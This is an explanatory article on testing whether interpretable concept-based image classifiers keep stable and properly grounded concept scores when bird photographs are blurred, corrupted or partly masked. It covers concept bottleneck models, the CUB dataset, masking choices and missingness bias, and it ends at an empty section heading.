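# Evaluating concept stability in interpretable image models under distortion and occlusion

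## Image models that explain themselves with concepts, and what can change when an image is damaged

A concept-based image classifier explains each prediction by naming properties it detects in the image. For example, a bird classifier might identify a species and list "curved beak" and "red wing" as its reasons. Suppose someone covers the beak with a grey patch, and the model still predicts the same species and lists "curved beak". Since the beak is hidden, the model must be relying on other parts of the image for that concept, perhaps the plumage, the shape of the head or the background.

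Whether this counts as a success depends on what the explanation is for. The explanation stayed the same when the image changed, which suggests reliability, but it now includes a concept that is not visible in the image. Judging such a case requires knowing something about how the model computes its concepts and what the grey patch covered.

### The concept bottleneck model

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and look for in an image, and a concept score is the number a model gives for how strongly it detects that property. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older design that puts these scores between the image and the prediction. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a function $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ concept scores, and a function $f$ turns those scores into a class. The prediction is therefore $f(g(x))$, and the image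 can influence the class only through the scores.

Three invented concepts are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the scores for "curved beak", "red wing" and "striped tail", each between 0 and 1, and let the model choose between species A and species B by two weighted sums:

$$s_A = 2c_1 + c_2 - c_3, \qquad s_B = c_2 + 2c_3.$$

For a clear photograph, $g$ gives the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Then $s_A = 1.8 + 0.8 - 0.1 = 2.5$ and $s_B = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$, so the model predicts species A. If concepts scoring above 0.5 count as active, the user sees the active set "curved beak" and "red wing". An expert who sees that the beak is straight can correct $c_1$ to 0, which lowers $s_A$ to 0.7 and switches the prediction to species B. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention.

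Training a CBM requires images with both concept labels and a class label. Koh and colleagues trained $f$ and $g$ in three ways, either separately, sequentially, or jointly. Joint training uses a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors. If $\lambda$ is small, the class loss can reshape the concept scores. In their bird experiments, $f$ was a single linear layer, as in the example above. The jointly trained CBM misclassified 19.9% of the test birds and got about 3% of the concept labels wrong. A comparable network trained without concepts misclassified 17.5% of the birds.

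### Three related designs

A concept embedding model (CEM) passes a whole vector for each concept to the class predictor, where a CBM passes one number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed it because a list of concepts rarely holds everything the class depends on, and a CBM with an incomplete list loses accuracy. For concept $i$ the network computes a vector $\hat{c}_i^+$ that stands for "present", a vector $\hat{c}_i^-$ that stands for "absent", and a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. It then mixes them:

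$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^-.$$

The user sees the probability, but the class predictor receives the mixture. An expert who disagrees with a probability of 0.1 can set it to 1, and the predictor then receives only $\hat{c}_i^+$. Because both vectors also depend on the image, the model can assign two photographs with identical probabilities to different classes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much this additional information contributes to accuracy. Their CEM identified the correct species in 76.9% of test images, while a linear classifier given only the CEM's concept scores reached 69.7%, so about seven points of accuracy come from information the scores don't show.

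A label-free CBM is trained without human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that mark each class, and filtered out phrases that were too long, too close to a class name or too close to one another. They then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure the similarity between every training image and every remaining phrase. They trained the concept layer to produce high scores on the images where CLIP's similarity was high, and dropped any concept whose scores didn't follow CLIP's closely enough. On birds, the final model had 211 concepts and 74.3% accuracy. Other versions skip the learned layer. LaBo, introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), uses CLIP's image-text similarities directly as the bottleneck. In both models,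 the score for "curved beak" is based on comparing a phrase with a whole photograph, and no step in the training ties the score to the beak.

A prototype model replaces the named concept with an example. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, divides its internal representation of an image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and compares each patch $z$ with learned prototypes $p_j$, ten for every class. Each prototype is the stored representation of a patch from a real training image. The score of a prototype is its similarity to the best-matching patch,

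$$\max_z \; \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and a weighted sum of these scores gives the class. In the example that Chen and colleagues work through, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Training needs no labels for parts or attributes, and the prototypes therefore come without names. A person has to look at the stored patch and decide what it shows. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, also produce features without names.)

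These designs score concepts on different scales, and few have a natural point at which a concept is "on". Evaluators therefore choose a threshold or take the $k$ highest scores. For example, *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) thresholds the continuous scores of a label-free CBM so that it has as many active concepts on average as the sparser model in the comparison. The set of active concepts depends partly on the evaluator's choice, so any claim that the set stayed the same is relative to the chosen threshold or $k$.

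### Three properties that come apart

Prediction robustness is how much the predicted class, or accuracy over many images, stays the same when images are altered. Concept stability is how much the active set or the concept scores stay the same between a clean image and its altered copy. Grounding is how much a concept score depends on the image region that shows the concept. An evaluator can measure robustness and stability by comparing outputs before and after the alteration, without knowing where anything is in the image. Measuring grounding requires knowing where the concept appears, because the test has to alter that region.

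The table continues the example above with three imaginary models. All three use the same two weighted sums and give the same scores on the clear photograph, but they behave differently when the beak is covered.

| Image and model | Curved beak | Red wing | Striped tail | $s_A$ | $s_B$ | Predicted species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph, all models | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.00 | A |
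| Beak covered, model X | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.46 | 1.00 | A |
| Beak covered, model Y | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | A |
| Beak covered, model Z | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.45 | B |

Model X is the classifier from the opening. Its prediction is robust and its concepts are almost perfectly stable, but its score for "curved beak" fell by only 0.02 when the beak disappeared. A concept whose score barely changes when its evidence is removed is stable but ungrounded. Model Y looks worse on a stability measure because it lost one of its two active concepts, but that concept's evidence was removed and the other scores did not change, which is what we would expect from grounded scores. A single drop is not conclusive, though, because some scores fall whenever any part of the image is covered. Model Z changes its prediction but keeps the same active set. All three of its scores shifted,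 including two whose evidence was intact, but none crossed the 0.5 threshold, so the active set does not show the change.

Real models can behave much like these. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that belongs to a concept, the concept scores of their CEM, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone who checked only the concept scores would have concluded that the blur hardly affected the model.

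Published definitions do not always separate these properties. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) treat an explanation as stable if it stays the same when the input is slightly altered, provided that the classification also stays the same. This condition suits their purpose because an explanation should change when the classification does. However, it also excludes every case like model Z, so a stability score computed this way should be reported with the share of classifications that changed.

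### Damage that leaves the evidence readable, and damage that removes it

Whether a concept score should stay the same after an image is altered depends on what happened to the evidence for the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features, here pixels, that is enough to decide whether the concept is present. For "curved beak", this is roughly the beak. Raman and colleagues argue that a concept score should depend on nothing outside this region. If a person can still use the region to decide whether the concept is present after the alteration, the score should stay the same. If the alteration destroys or hides the region, nothing in the image supports the score, and a score that stays the same is based on something else.

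Both corruption (noise, blur, fog, compression) and occlusion can either remove the evidence for a concept or leave it readable. A branch in front of a bird's tail hides the tail but leaves the beak in full view. Strong blur can erase the fine stripes on a wing but leave its colour clear, so the same blurred photograph can be a fair test of stability for "red wing" and a test of lost evidence for "striped wing". Evaluators therefore need to check whether the evidence is still readable for each concept under each alteration.

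Models also fail when the evidence in an image is intact. Nauta and Seifert report an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, who compressed images or added noise too faint for people to notice. ProtoPNet's similarity scores dropped drastically, although a person would have matched the same parts as before. Training on altered images made the scores steadier but reduced accuracy somewhat.

Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the background changes but the bird does not. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, pairing every species with one type of place in training and a different type in the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the jointly trained CBM misclassified 48.2%. The CBM's concept error was 6.9%, against 3.1% in the ordinary experiment. With 112 concepts, that is an increase from three or four wrong labels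 per image to about eight, and the class error more than doubled. Average concept error can make a serious disturbance look small because it covers many concepts, most of them absent from any given bird.

### Who needs the answer

Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who grades knee osteoarthritis with a model's help. She can check whether the model detected a bone spur, and if the spur is an artefact of the image, she can correct that one score and see the severity grade change. In a simulation that replaced predicted concepts with the true ones, correcting two of ten concepts lowered the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. No radiologists took part, and Koh and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need studies with people. Nauta and Seifert list X-rays, MRI scans, mammograms and CT scans among the medical uses of prototype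 models.

An ungrounded score can harm such a user in two ways. She may believe that the model found a spur in a part of the image where nothing is legible, and her corrections may not work as intended. Saralajew and colleagues explain the second problem using the beak. The class predictor learns how to use a score from the scores that $g$ actually produces. If the score for "curved beak" follows signs of the species elsewhere in the picture, the weight of 2 in the example above is a weight on those signs. When a person looks at the beak and changes the score, the predictor treats a judgement about the beak as evidence about the species as a whole. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, so this is only reasoning about a precondition, but it is still a strong reason to test grounding before inviting anyone to correct a model through its concepts. Someone who only wants species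 counts from a wildlife camera could reasonably stop at prediction robustness.

### The bird dataset behind most of the experiments

Most experiments on these questions use CUB, a collection of bird photographs that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 images of 200 species, with 60 images for most species. Every image is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part of the bird, so they are a natural choice of concepts.

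For each image, CUB also records a keypoint (a pixel position) for each of 15 body parts, such as the beak, and whether that part is visible. Five crowdworkers marked every image, and the official position is the median of their clicks. An evaluator who wants to cover the beak can therefore place a patch at its keypoint and leave out photographs in which a branch or the bird's pose already hides the beak. The evaluator still has to choose the patch's size, because a keypoint doesn't show the part's outline.

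Few concept models use all 312 attributes. A single crowdworker labeled the attributes in each image, and the labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept only the attributes that were then present in at least ten species, which left 112. Many later studies adopted this version. Its labels are class-level, meaning that all images of a species share them, even when a photograph does not show the attribute. The knee X-rays in Koh and colleagues' study had instance-level labels, given to each image separately.

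Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some of the dataset's images also appear in ImageNet, the large collection that many vision networks train on before they are adapted to birds. A network may therefore already have trained on undamaged versions of some CUB test photographs.

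## What a concept score should do when its evidence is hidden

When a patch covers a bird's beak, a fall in the "curved beak" score is evidence of grounding but also of instability, and a steady score is evidence of the reverse. Either result can be interpreted as good, so the evaluator has to decide how the score should behave for each concept and each alteration before running the model.

The table shows how the "curved beak" score should behave in four cases. It has two columns of answers because people read concept scores in two ways. A high score can mean that a curved beak is visible in this photograph, or that this bird has a curved beak whether or not the photograph shows it.

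| What happens to the evidence | Example | Expected if the score means "visible here" | Expected if the score means "true of this bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted but still readable | Light noise over the whole photograph | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Partly hidden | A twig crosses the beak | Stays the same if the rest of the beak still shows the curve, otherwise falls | Stays the same, or falls somewhat if the rest of the bird is a weak guide to the beak |
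| Fully hidden | A patch covers the beak | Falls | May stay high if the rest of the bird supports it, otherwise falls |
| Intact, with only unrelated regions hidden | A patch covers the tail | Stays the same | Stays almost the same, because the beak is in view |

Under both readings, the score should stay steady while the beak is still clearly visible, whether the image has added noise or a patch over the tail. The readings differ only when the beak can no longer be seen, so an evaluator can run tests with a visible beak before deciding what the scores mean. A model that fails those tests is wrong under either reading.

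Partly hidden evidence requires the most judgement. One photograph can contain several local regions for the same concept, each enough to decide whether it is present. If a wing has ten stripes, any three may be enough to call it striped, so a twig across half the wing should not change the score for "striped wing". The same twig across the tip of a beak may hide the only part that curves. The share of the region that is covered is therefore a poor guide to how the score should change, and asking people whether they can still decide from the altered image is safer. A concept that depends on the whole image has no unrelated region to cover, because its local region is every pixel. Raman and colleagues exclude such concepts because no model can use pixels outside that region.

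If a score should fall when the evidence is hidden, we also need to specify the value it should fall to. Suppose 20% of the birds in a collection have curved beaks, but 90% of the birds with one particular plumage do. When a patch covers the beak of a bird with that plumage, a score of 0 would mean "no curved beak in view", 0.2 would mean "no information", and 0.9 would be the best guess from the plumage. In one of their tests, Raman and colleagues expected masking to pull confident predictions towards 0.5, the point of greatest doubt for a yes-or-no question. For a rare concept, 0.5 is still well above the base rate. It is also the usual threshold for the active set, so a tiny change in the score switches the concept on or off. The choice affects absent concepts too. If hidden evidence should produce doubt, the low score for "straight beak" ought to rise when the patch is added, but if the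 score means "visible here", it ought to stay low.

### Visible in the photograph, or true of the bird

There is a good case for inferring the value of a hidden concept. A birdwatcher who recognises a flamingo with its head behind a reed does not doubt that it has a bent beak. The class predictor in a CBM may also need the inferred value. In the earlier example, an expert who saw a straight beak set "curved beak" to 0, which correctly switched the prediction to species B. If a twig hides the beak and the score drops to 0, the predictor makes the same switch because it cannot distinguish a hidden beak from a straight one.

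Raman and colleagues reject the argument that using evidence from elsewhere in the image is a benefit. They grant that correlated features can make concept predictions accurate, but object that the score then no longer measures the concept it is named after. If a model predicts a bird's tail colour from its head and body, the tail score depends on the head and body. They add that such a score is less robust, because it changes when something irrelevant to the concept changes. Inferring concepts this way could also make the explanation circular. If the model gives "bent beak" a high score because it has recognised a flamingo, then the bent beak can't be independent evidence that the bird is a flamingo.

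A related dispute concerns leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts themselves express. Raman and colleagues distinguish leakage from locality, which concerns whether a score changes when pixels outside the local region change. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote their paper and led the work on CEMs, has since argued that leakage is not always harmful. As Saralajew and colleagues summarise his argument, a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, provided that it is "properly localized". Saralajew and colleagues agree, and they count CUB among the datasets with incomplete lists. They add that judging whether leakage is benign requires knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the scores remain grounded.

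This defence is about what the model as a whole needs to work. It gives no particular reason for a score labelled "curved beak" to stay high when the beak is out of sight. Where a person will check the explanation against the photograph, "visible here" is the safer default, because it is the only reading they can check. An evaluator who prefers the other reading can still test the model by editing the photograph to give the bird a plainly straight beak. The score for "curved beak" should then fall on both readings, because direct evidence ought to outweigh a guess from the plumage, so a score that stays high is not an inference about the individual bird.

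### Why models fill in hidden concepts

Training rewards a correct concept score regardless of which part of the image it came from. In a standard image network, each internal feature can draw on most or all of the photograph, so the part of the network that scores "white tail" can also use the chest. Raman and colleagues point out that when a bird's tail is out of view, a model can only predict the tail's colour from other cues, such as the colour of the chest. They suggest that models may learn to rely on these cues from such photographs.

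They also prove a theorem about how well a model can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose that a model knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another concept, $c_j$, from those alone. A cue is a known concept $c_i$ with a particular value $r$ that points to a value $q$ of the unknown concept. "White chest is present" might be a cue for "white tail is present". Suppose that there are $s$ cues, and that each satisfies

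$$P(c_j = q \mid c_i = r) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(c_i = r) \ge \beta.$$

Each cue is then right at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the time and occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the images. The theorem states that some predictor using only the known concepts has an error of at most

$$P(\hat{c}_j \ne c_j) \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs this predictor, which checks the cues in a fixed order and uses the first one that occurs in the image to decide the answer. If none occurs, it predicts that the concept is absent. The term $\alpha$ covers the images in which a cue gives the wrong answer, and $(1-\beta)^s$ covers the images in which no cue occurs.

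With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 5$, the bound is $0.05 + 0.5^5$, or about 0.081. Five cues that each occur in half the images, and are each right 95% of the time, would let a model predict the colour of a hidden tail with an error of about 8%.

This figure assumes that the five cues occur independently, an assumption the theorem does not state. The proof multiplies the cues' separate chances of being missing to get the chance that all five are missing. Suppose instead that the cues always occur together, so that half the images show all five and half show none, and that the hidden concept is present in half of the images without cues. The best possible predictor is then wrong in 5% of the images with cues and 50% of those without, or 27.5% overall, which is more than three times the supposed maximum. Bird concepts often occur together like this because a species determines many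 of them at once.

Dependence can also make the guess easier. If a white chest means a white tail and a chest of another colour means a tail of another colour, each with 95% reliability, then a single concept supplies two cues, and exactly one of them occurs in every image. The error is 5%, although the formula with $s = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$ allows 30%. (The proof makes a similar assumption in the first term, where it takes a cue to be just as reliable when the earlier cues are missing as it is in general.)

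The theorem is better read as describing how filling in can work than as predicting error rates. It shows that a predictor of this kind exists, not that training will find it. Raman and colleagues draw a practical lesson about the training data. If a collection of fruit contains cherries but no strawberries, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together, and a model can't learn the difference. More varied combinations of concepts help, but correlation can't be the whole explanation, since they also found scores that depended on outside pixels in synthetic images whose shapes were independent of one another.

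### Concepts that remain after their pixels are gone

A more direct test is to remove a concept from the picture and then look for it inside the network. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, did this with ordinary image classifiers, which have no concept bottleneck. They measured a concept's strength as the cosine similarity between the network's internal representation of the image and CLIP's text embedding of captions such as "a photo of a" followed by the concept's name. For networks other than CLIP, they used a learned linear map to translate the image representation into CLIP's space. They counted the concept as present if the similarity was positive.

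The researchers first searched for minimal sets of concepts whose removal from the model's internal representation would change the predicted class. For some ship images, one such set was "sea" and "freight". They then removed the same concepts from the pictures using a diffusion model, an image generator that can also edit photographs from written instructions. It removed the sea and the freight from images of ships, antlers and a wildlife background from deer, the driver and the parking area from cars, and the marsh and aquarium setting from frogs. It usually filled the gaps with white, but in some ship images it replaced the sea with dirt or grass.

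The classifiers still assigned 96% of the edited images to their original class. The concepts removed from the images also kept positive strengths, whereas removing them from the internal representation would have set those strengths to zero. Canizales and colleagues conclude that vision encoders potentially infer concepts from context when the pixels showing them have been removed.

The result fits the theorem well, but it is weaker than it first appears. A ship on grass is still a ship, so the 96% is little evidence about the concepts. "Wildlife" is an odd concept to remove from a picture that still contains a deer, because its strength should stay positive. Similarity to a caption is also a loose measure of a concept's presence. CLIP learned from captioned images in which ships and the sea often appear together, so a picture of a ship may resemble the word "sea" without any inference about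 hidden water. Canizales and colleagues do not report how many images they edited or how far the strengths fell. A strength that started at 0.30 would count as "still positive" whether it fell to 0.29 or to 0.02. A comparison with concepts that were never in the picture would help separate these explanations.

### How the labels settle the question

The usual class-level labels in CUB largely train a model to score whether the bird has a feature rather than whether the feature is visible. They mark "red wing" as positive in every photograph of a red-winged species, even when a branch hides the wing. Training therefore penalizes a model for lowering its score when the wing is hidden, but not for inferring that the hidden wing is red.

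Saralajew and colleagues measured how often these class-level labels match what annotators recorded for each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Among the pairs annotated with the highest certainty, about 55% of the total, agreement rises only to about 84%, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause of the disagreement.

At 82% agreement, about 20 of the 112 labels are in dispute for an average photograph. Hidden parts explain only some of these. In 64–65% of the disagreements, or roughly 13 labels per photograph, the annotator saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. In the other 7, the label is positive and the annotator did not see the concept. The larger group arises mainly because the majority vote within each species erases differences between males and females or between plumages. A class-level label therefore means "typical of this species",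 and it can be wrong for an individual with unusual plumage even when the bird is in full view.

These labels also let a model take a shortcut by recognising the species from any part of the photograph and then assigning the concepts listed for that species. If it always gets the species right, it scores 100% on concept accuracy without assessing the beak or wings separately. Covering the beak will not lower the "curved beak" score as long as the species remains recognisable, so the concept will appear very stable.

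High concept accuracy can be a warning sign. Saralajew and colleagues reason that a model that reported exactly what each photograph shows would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time. The CBM and the CEM they trained on those labels both matched about 95%. They conclude that accuracy well above 82% requires predicting typical concepts that the photograph does not show. But 82% is not a firm limit, because the per-image annotations also contain errors. Some crowdworkers marked body and tail concepts as present when only the head was in view. Where the worker was wrong and the majority vote was right, a model that correctly reported what was visible would agree with the vote.

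The same annotations give a rough idea of how accurate a classifier could be if it used only visible concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the true per-image concept labels, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds correctly. Guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, so the concepts are quite informative, but reported accuracies for widely used CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%. The gap has several possible sources, including class information that bypasses the concept scores. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because a yes-or-no label for "red wing" omits the shade of red, which a model can detect. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the centre of a reference band rather than a ceiling.

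This figure lends some support to Espinosa Zarlenga's argument. Model builders who required every CUB score to reflect only what is visible might lose a lot of accuracy, so they have a standing incentive to let the scores reflect other information too. Evaluators therefore have reason to test scores for hidden concepts against per-image labels wherever those labels exist. CUB's annotators could mark an attribute as not visible, so the dataset provides naturally hidden examples that don't require an artificial patch.

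### Models that mark or recover a hidden concept

A single number cannot distinguish "the beak is straight" from "the beak is out of sight", but some models also represent uncertainty. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models (ProbCBMs) represent each concept with a normal distribution over vectors, where a CEM uses a fixed vector, and a wide distribution can indicate that the concept is uncertain. When a patch hides the evidence for a concept, the uncertainty should rise whether or not the score changes. Raman and colleagues included ProbCBMs in their masking tests but measured only the concept predictions, which changed by less than 0.01 on birds, so their results don't show whether the uncertainty changes.

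Other models, such as ReCBM (August 2026), try to recover a doubtful concept from related ones. A recovered value is an inference, so it belongs under "true of this bird" in the table, and a user should be able to tell it from a value that the model read off the image.

ReCBM's tests corrupt entries in the list of concepts rather than pixels in the image. This is a reasonable way to test recovery in isolation, but it leaves out some effects of a real obstruction. Corrupting the entry for "curved beak" can leave related entries correct, whereas a twig covering the beak may change several scores at once, including some that the recovery relies on. The network may also score the hidden beak so confidently that nothing marks the entry as doubtful and triggers the recovery step.

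## How to distort images and remove parts of them

Corruptions such as noise and blur affect the whole photograph but often leave the evidence for a concept visible, so they suit tests of stability. Removing a region suits tests of grounding. However, blur can erase a concept that the evaluator meant to keep, and a patch that covers a region can introduce a colour or shape of its own.

### Corruptions and their severities

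The usual starting point is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet's validation images, producing 75 corrupted copies of each. CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 classes. Each corruption is a short program, so an evaluator can also run it on CUB.

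The table groups the 15 types into their four families. The last two columns are inferences about bird concepts from what each program does to the pixels.

| Family | Types | Evidence likely to disappear first | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Thin stripes and other fine patterns | Speckles that resemble spots |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Spots, stripes, thin outlines | Streaks and doubled edges |
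| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Pale colours, and anything under the snow or frost | White marks, paler plumage |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Slight colour differences, fine texture | Bent outlines, square blocks |

Elastic distortion can bend a straight beak. If the "curved beak" score then rises, the higher score may be correct for the altered image. Snow can make a plain back look spotted, and frost hides parts of the bird. For pairs like these, the original concept label may no longer be right, so the evaluator should relabel the altered images or leave the pair out.

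Fog and pixelation at severity 3 do different amounts of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for this by dividing a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, AlexNet being an older network. Concept scores have no standard reference like this, so it is better to report each corruption separately before averaging. Image size also matters because some corruption settings are in pixels. A blur applied to a 500-pixel-wide photograph becomes less than half as wide when the photograph is shrunk to 224 pixels, the width many networks take. Resizing images before corrupting them avoids this problem.

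### Checking that the concept is still visible

As blur increases, "spotted" becomes unrecognizable long before "large" does, so one severity limit won't work for every concept. The most direct way to check whether a concept is still recognizable is to ask people. For each concept, the evaluator corrupts equal numbers of photographs with and without it, then asks people who have not seen the originals whether the concept is present. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The figures below are invented examples for defocus blur.

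| Concept | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted breast | 96% | 93% | 71% | 52% |
| Red wing | 98% | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| Large bird | 94% | 94% | 93% | 92% |

If the evaluator accepts a loss of up to five percentage points, "large bird" passes at all three severities, "red wing" passes up to severity 3, and "spotted breast" passes only at severity 1. At severity 5, people are almost guessing about the spots, so a steady model score is a warning sign. At severity 3, some photographs still show the spots and others don't, so the evaluator could keep only the photographs on which most people answer correctly.

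People also infer concepts they can't see. They may call a blurred cardinal's wing red without seeing the colour, because they know cardinals are red. Showing them only the wing prevents this, but it makes "large bird" impossible to judge, because they need to see the surroundings to estimate size.

An independent detector costs less than a panel of people. Recent segmentation models take a phrase and return the outline of the matching region, or nothing if they find no match. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, GroundedSAM, to filter proposed concepts, keeping only those it found in at least 15% of the images of their class. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) similarly discarded any concept for which SAM3 returned no valid region.

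Those filters ran on ordinary images. On a corrupted image, a correct outline is fairly good evidence that the concept is still readable, but a missing outline is ambiguous because the detector may fail at a level of blur where a person could still recognize the concept. I would trust a detector here only after comparing it with human answers on a sample of the same corrupted images.

### What to put in place of a removed region

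Most image networks need a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing its pixel values with others. The evaluator has to choose both the region and the replacement. The region can be a random patch or a superpixel, for example, and either can be combined with any replacement.

| Method | What it removes | What it adds | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | All colour and texture in the region | A dark shape with hard edges | To compare with earlier studies that used it |
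| Mean fill | All colour and texture in the region | A flat patch of the dataset's average colour | As a first choice for small parts |
| Blur | Fine pattern, but not rough colour | A soft smear | For "striped" or "spotted", when colour should stay |
| Inpainting | The original content | Invented content, possibly the same concept | For whole objects on simple backgrounds |
| Random patches | A random share of the image | A scatter of holes | To measure sensitivity to missing pixels in general |
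| Superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels) | Areas of roughly uniform colour | Edges that follow the object | When no part masks exist |
| Dropped transformer tokens | Whole square patches | No new pixels | For vision transformers |

Black is a poor fill colour when the concepts include colours. A black patch over a yellow beak removes the evidence for "yellow beak" but also looks somewhat like a black beak. The term "zero fill" is ambiguous because many networks first subtract the dataset's average colour from every image. A zero is black if inserted before that step and the average colour if inserted after it. A study should state which fill colour it used.

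Inpainting uses a second network to fill the removed region with plausible content. Russo and colleagues removed concepts with the inpainting network LaMa and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The result looks more like a photograph than an image with a black patch does, but if the evaluator removes a bird's beak, the inpainter may draw a new one. If the new beak is also curved, the "curved beak" score should stay high, and the evaluator learns nothing about grounding. A straight beak should lower the score because the image now contains evidence against the concept. The diffusion edits of ships described earlier had a similar problem, since grass or dirt sometimes replaced the sea. After inpainting, the evaluator should repeat the visibility check and exclude images in which the concept is still present.

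Removing random patches often leaves part of a small concept visible. If a beak occupies two of the 196 patches in a 14-by-14 grid and the evaluator removes a quarter of the patches at random, the chance of hiding at least part of the beak is about 44%, but the chance of hiding all of it is only about 6%. Target size also mattered in tests on satellite images. In *Hide and Seek*, Papazafeiropoulos, Bountos and colleagues (2026) dropped random patches at test time from transformers trained on whole images. The models stayed competitive under moderate removal, but for marine debris, where most targets are small, performance held only while about three-quarters of the patches remained.

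Superpixels are useful when nobody has marked the parts. LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, switches superpixels on and off in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to scores for concepts such as lesions and blood vessels in photographs of the retina. It gives altered images more weight the closer they are to the original, which limits the influence of images with most of their content missing. The fitted model is an approximation, however, and an evaluator who already has a mask for a part such as the beak can measure the change directly.

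### When a score falls because of the mask

A photograph with a black rectangle in it is unlike anything in most training sets, so a concept score may fall because the rectangle disturbs the network, even if the score never depended on the hidden pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues called this effect missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022).

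In one experiment, researchers divided each image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and removed more and more of them. For a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, they painted the patches black, and its predictions drifted towards a few classes that resemble the pattern of holes, such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original object. The order of removal made little difference, since predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

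Jain and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which converts each patch into a vector called a token and then combines information across tokens. A transformer can process a shorter list of tokens, so they deleted the tokens for the removed patches. The transformer kept many of its original predictions after losing large parts of the image, and when its answer changed, it was usually to a related class. The comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, but it is still good evidence against treating black pixels as neutral.

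Retraining is an older remedy. In ROAR (remove and retrain), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) removed the pixels that an explanation ranked as important, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the network had been retrained on masked images, a fall in accuracy was easier to attribute to lost information. Jain and colleagues found that retraining with half the patches removed at random also greatly reduced the ResNet's bias.

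Retraining complicates concept tests because the evaluator is then testing a different model. If the covered photographs keep their original concept labels, retraining also rewards the model for predicting concepts it can't see, as class-level labels do. The scores then change less under masks without depending more on what is visible. An evaluator who retrains should change a concept's label when the mask covers it, at least if the score is supposed to mean "visible here".

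ROAD (remove and debias), from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed region harder for the network to detect. Rong and colleagues were concerned that the outline of the removed pixels can itself reveal the class. The outline can also reveal a concept. If a mask follows the exact edge of a curved beak, a person could still tell from the silhouette that the beak is curved. A rectangle or a generously enlarged oval hides the curve. The exact outline would do less harm for "yellow beak", because the silhouette does not show the colour.

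### Recent corrections, and their limits for concept scores

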